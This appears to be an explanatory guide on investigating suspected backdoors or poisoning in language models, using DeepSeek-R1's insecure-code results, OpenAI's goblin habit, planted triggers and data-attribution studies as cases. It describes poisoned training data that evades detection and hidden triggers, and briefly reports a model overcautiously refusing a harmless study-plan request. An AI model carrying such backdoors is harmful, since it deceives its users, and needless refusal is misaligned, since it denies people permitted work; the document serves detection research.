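With only 100 answers per condition, the first test had less than a one in three chance of finding a significant difference if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%. It would have needed about 400 answers per condition for an 80% chance. The tasks or the grading must also have differed from CrowdStrike's, because R1's code counted as vulnerable 85% of the time in this test even without a trigger. That left little room for a trigger to make it worse. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the approach may have been at fault and that CrowdStrike left out many details needed to repeat its work. The attempt weakens CrowdStrike's claim somewhat but doesn't refute it.

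Once a result has held up, the checker should find which part of the input causes it by removing details one at a time or replacing them with neutral ones. For R1, this means testing prompts that mention Tibet without the control system, the control system without Tibet, and the control system in another country. If adding only "Tibet" produces the effect, the checker has a much simpler trigger to investigate. If the effect disappears when either detail is missing, the combination may be the trigger. If any extra detail has the same effect, the model is probably just sensitive to longer or more specific prompts.

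*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) shows how controls can make an apparent effect disappear. It tested whether six models wrote different code when a prompt described work on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a nuclear plant. An automatic scan found weaknesses in 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from infrastructure prompts. But the infrastructure prompts also changed some of the tasks. With the tasks kept the same and only the terminology replaced, the rate was 13.2%. Prompts about online shops and education, written in the same way as the infrastructure prompts, gave 10.5%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the original gap disappeared when two of the nine kinds of weakness were excluded.

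DeepSeek-R1 was the outlier in this study, but in the opposite direction from CrowdStrike's. The scan found weaknesses in only 1.8% of R1's programs, compared with 11.6% to 16.1% for the other five models. However, R1 produced code for just 43% of the prompts, and most of its other answers were empty. A model can look unusually safe because it seldom answers, so a checker should count refusals, empty answers and faulty answers separately.

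### Removing the wrapper and comparing related models

The next step is to test the model without the standing instructions, filters and search tools that surround it in a product. If the behaviour persists, its cause is in the weights. If it disappears, the checker should ask who wrote the instructions or configured the filter. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan, which Claude Sonnet 4 answered. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute this to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus. An outsider using an API often can't remove everything around the model, so a behaviour that persists in their test may still come from a hidden instruction.

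Sometimes removing the wrapper removes only part of the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation into its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit was strongest in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful. Those responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

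But the instructions were only a partial explanation, because training had changed the model itself. As training continued, creature words became more common with the Nerdy instructions, and by nearly the same proportion without them.

Testing earlier versions, the base model and derived models can show when a behaviour entered. If an earlier version lacks the behaviour, the checker can concentrate on what changed between that version and the suspect model. If the base model has it, later fine-tuning is not the original source. If a derived model has it, the behaviour either survived further training or was learned from the parent's outputs. If a derived model lacks it, the later training may have erased it. A checker can also make a derived model by fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data, as in the last step of Lie Detector, but a behaviour that survives may still be a backdoor.

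A base model can appear to lack a behaviour because it doesn't yet answer like an assistant. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared an OLMo base model with a version they had fine-tuned as an assistant. Only 14.5% of the base model's replies counted as usable assistant answers. When they started the base model's reasoning with "Okay," its behaviour moved closer to the fine-tuned model's. A checker should try a prefix like this before concluding that fine-tuning introduced a behaviour.

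A checker who has the models' weights can also look inside the models for the source of a difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a tool that breaks down the activations of two models into features, some shared and some reserved for one model. Comparing Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, with Llama 3.1, they found a Qwen feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen write propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama.

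Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Chinese political feature in a DeepSeek model built on a Qwen base. That model might have inherited the feature from Qwen or learned it from R1, whose answers it was trained on. They make no claim about whether explicit training or something in the data produced any of these features. Finding the part of a model that controls a behaviour helps confirm that the behaviour is real, but doesn't show who put it there. Most of the features reserved for one model had no meaningful connection with behaviour.

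### Searching the training data and retraining

A developer can search its training data for examples of the behaviour and check whether any of its rewards encourage it. OpenAI compared answers that used creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

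If the search finds matching examples, the checker has a possible cause and can trace who supplied them. But the behaviour may also have produced the examples. OpenAI had used its models' own answers as training data, so a habit that began with the reward could have produced examples that then strengthened it. Finding nothing is weak evidence against poisoning, since Draganov and colleagues' pro-Reagan examples looked ordinary even to a model that had been told how the attack worked.

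Programs that rank training examples by their estimated influence can mislead too. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested several on a small model that had learned, through rewards, to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The programs identified the responsible stage of training more than four times as often as chance. But a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked the stages only by how much they had changed the model did as well or better in two of three runs. A high rank is therefore a reason to test whether an example caused the behaviour, not proof that it did.

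The strongest test is to retrain the model without the suspected data. Because any removal can change a model, the developer should also do a separate run that removes the same amount of randomly chosen data instead. In an earlier, similar experiment by Nautiyal, removing the answers that had earned the extra reward lowered the rate of the planted behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing random answers made no difference. In the first run, the behaviour still appeared about 65% of the time, because the model had already learned it from ten examples used before the rewards. A partial drop can mean the developer has found one source and missed another.

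Removing data worked well for Rosser and Lee when the harmful behaviour had a narrow source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model then chose 6,000 examples to remove, nearly all of them financial advice, and retraining without them lowered the rate to zero. Removing 6,000 at random lowered it only to 13.9%. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that a model complied with harmful requests significantly less often after the examples that seemed to have taught it to do so were removed.

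For broad habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument, removing the most suspicious 10% of examples was usually no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but the model kept using the phrase after the removal. Training on coding problems alone also produced many of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model had already learned them and that fine-tuning brought them out. So if a behaviour survives retraining, the cause may be in an earlier training stage, spread over much of the data, or in examples the search missed.

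OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures. Its explanation is well supported, but it gives no figures for a model trained after both changes, which would be the final confirmation. For R1, only DeepSeek could search the data or retrain the model, because it published the weights without the training data.

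### Wording the finding

A report of an alarm should give the behaviour, the conditions and the rates, name the reference models, and list the causes that the tests have not excluded. It should also give the number of answers and any failed attempts to repeat the result. For the CrowdStrike study, an accurate summary would be:

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of answers when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% without added details. CrowdStrike did not publish rates for the Western comparison models given the same details. A smaller attempt to repeat the result used different tasks and found no clear effect. Possible causes of the increase CrowdStrike measured include chance, the mention of a control system, gaps in the training data, a side effect of political training, and deliberate tampering.

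Published reactions went much further. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* implies intent with the verb "injects" and turns CrowdStrike's "up to 50%" into a flat 50%. US congressman Darin LaHood said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. Uren considers that claim not entirely justified on technical grounds, and CrowdStrike itself had said that DeepSeek was unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code.
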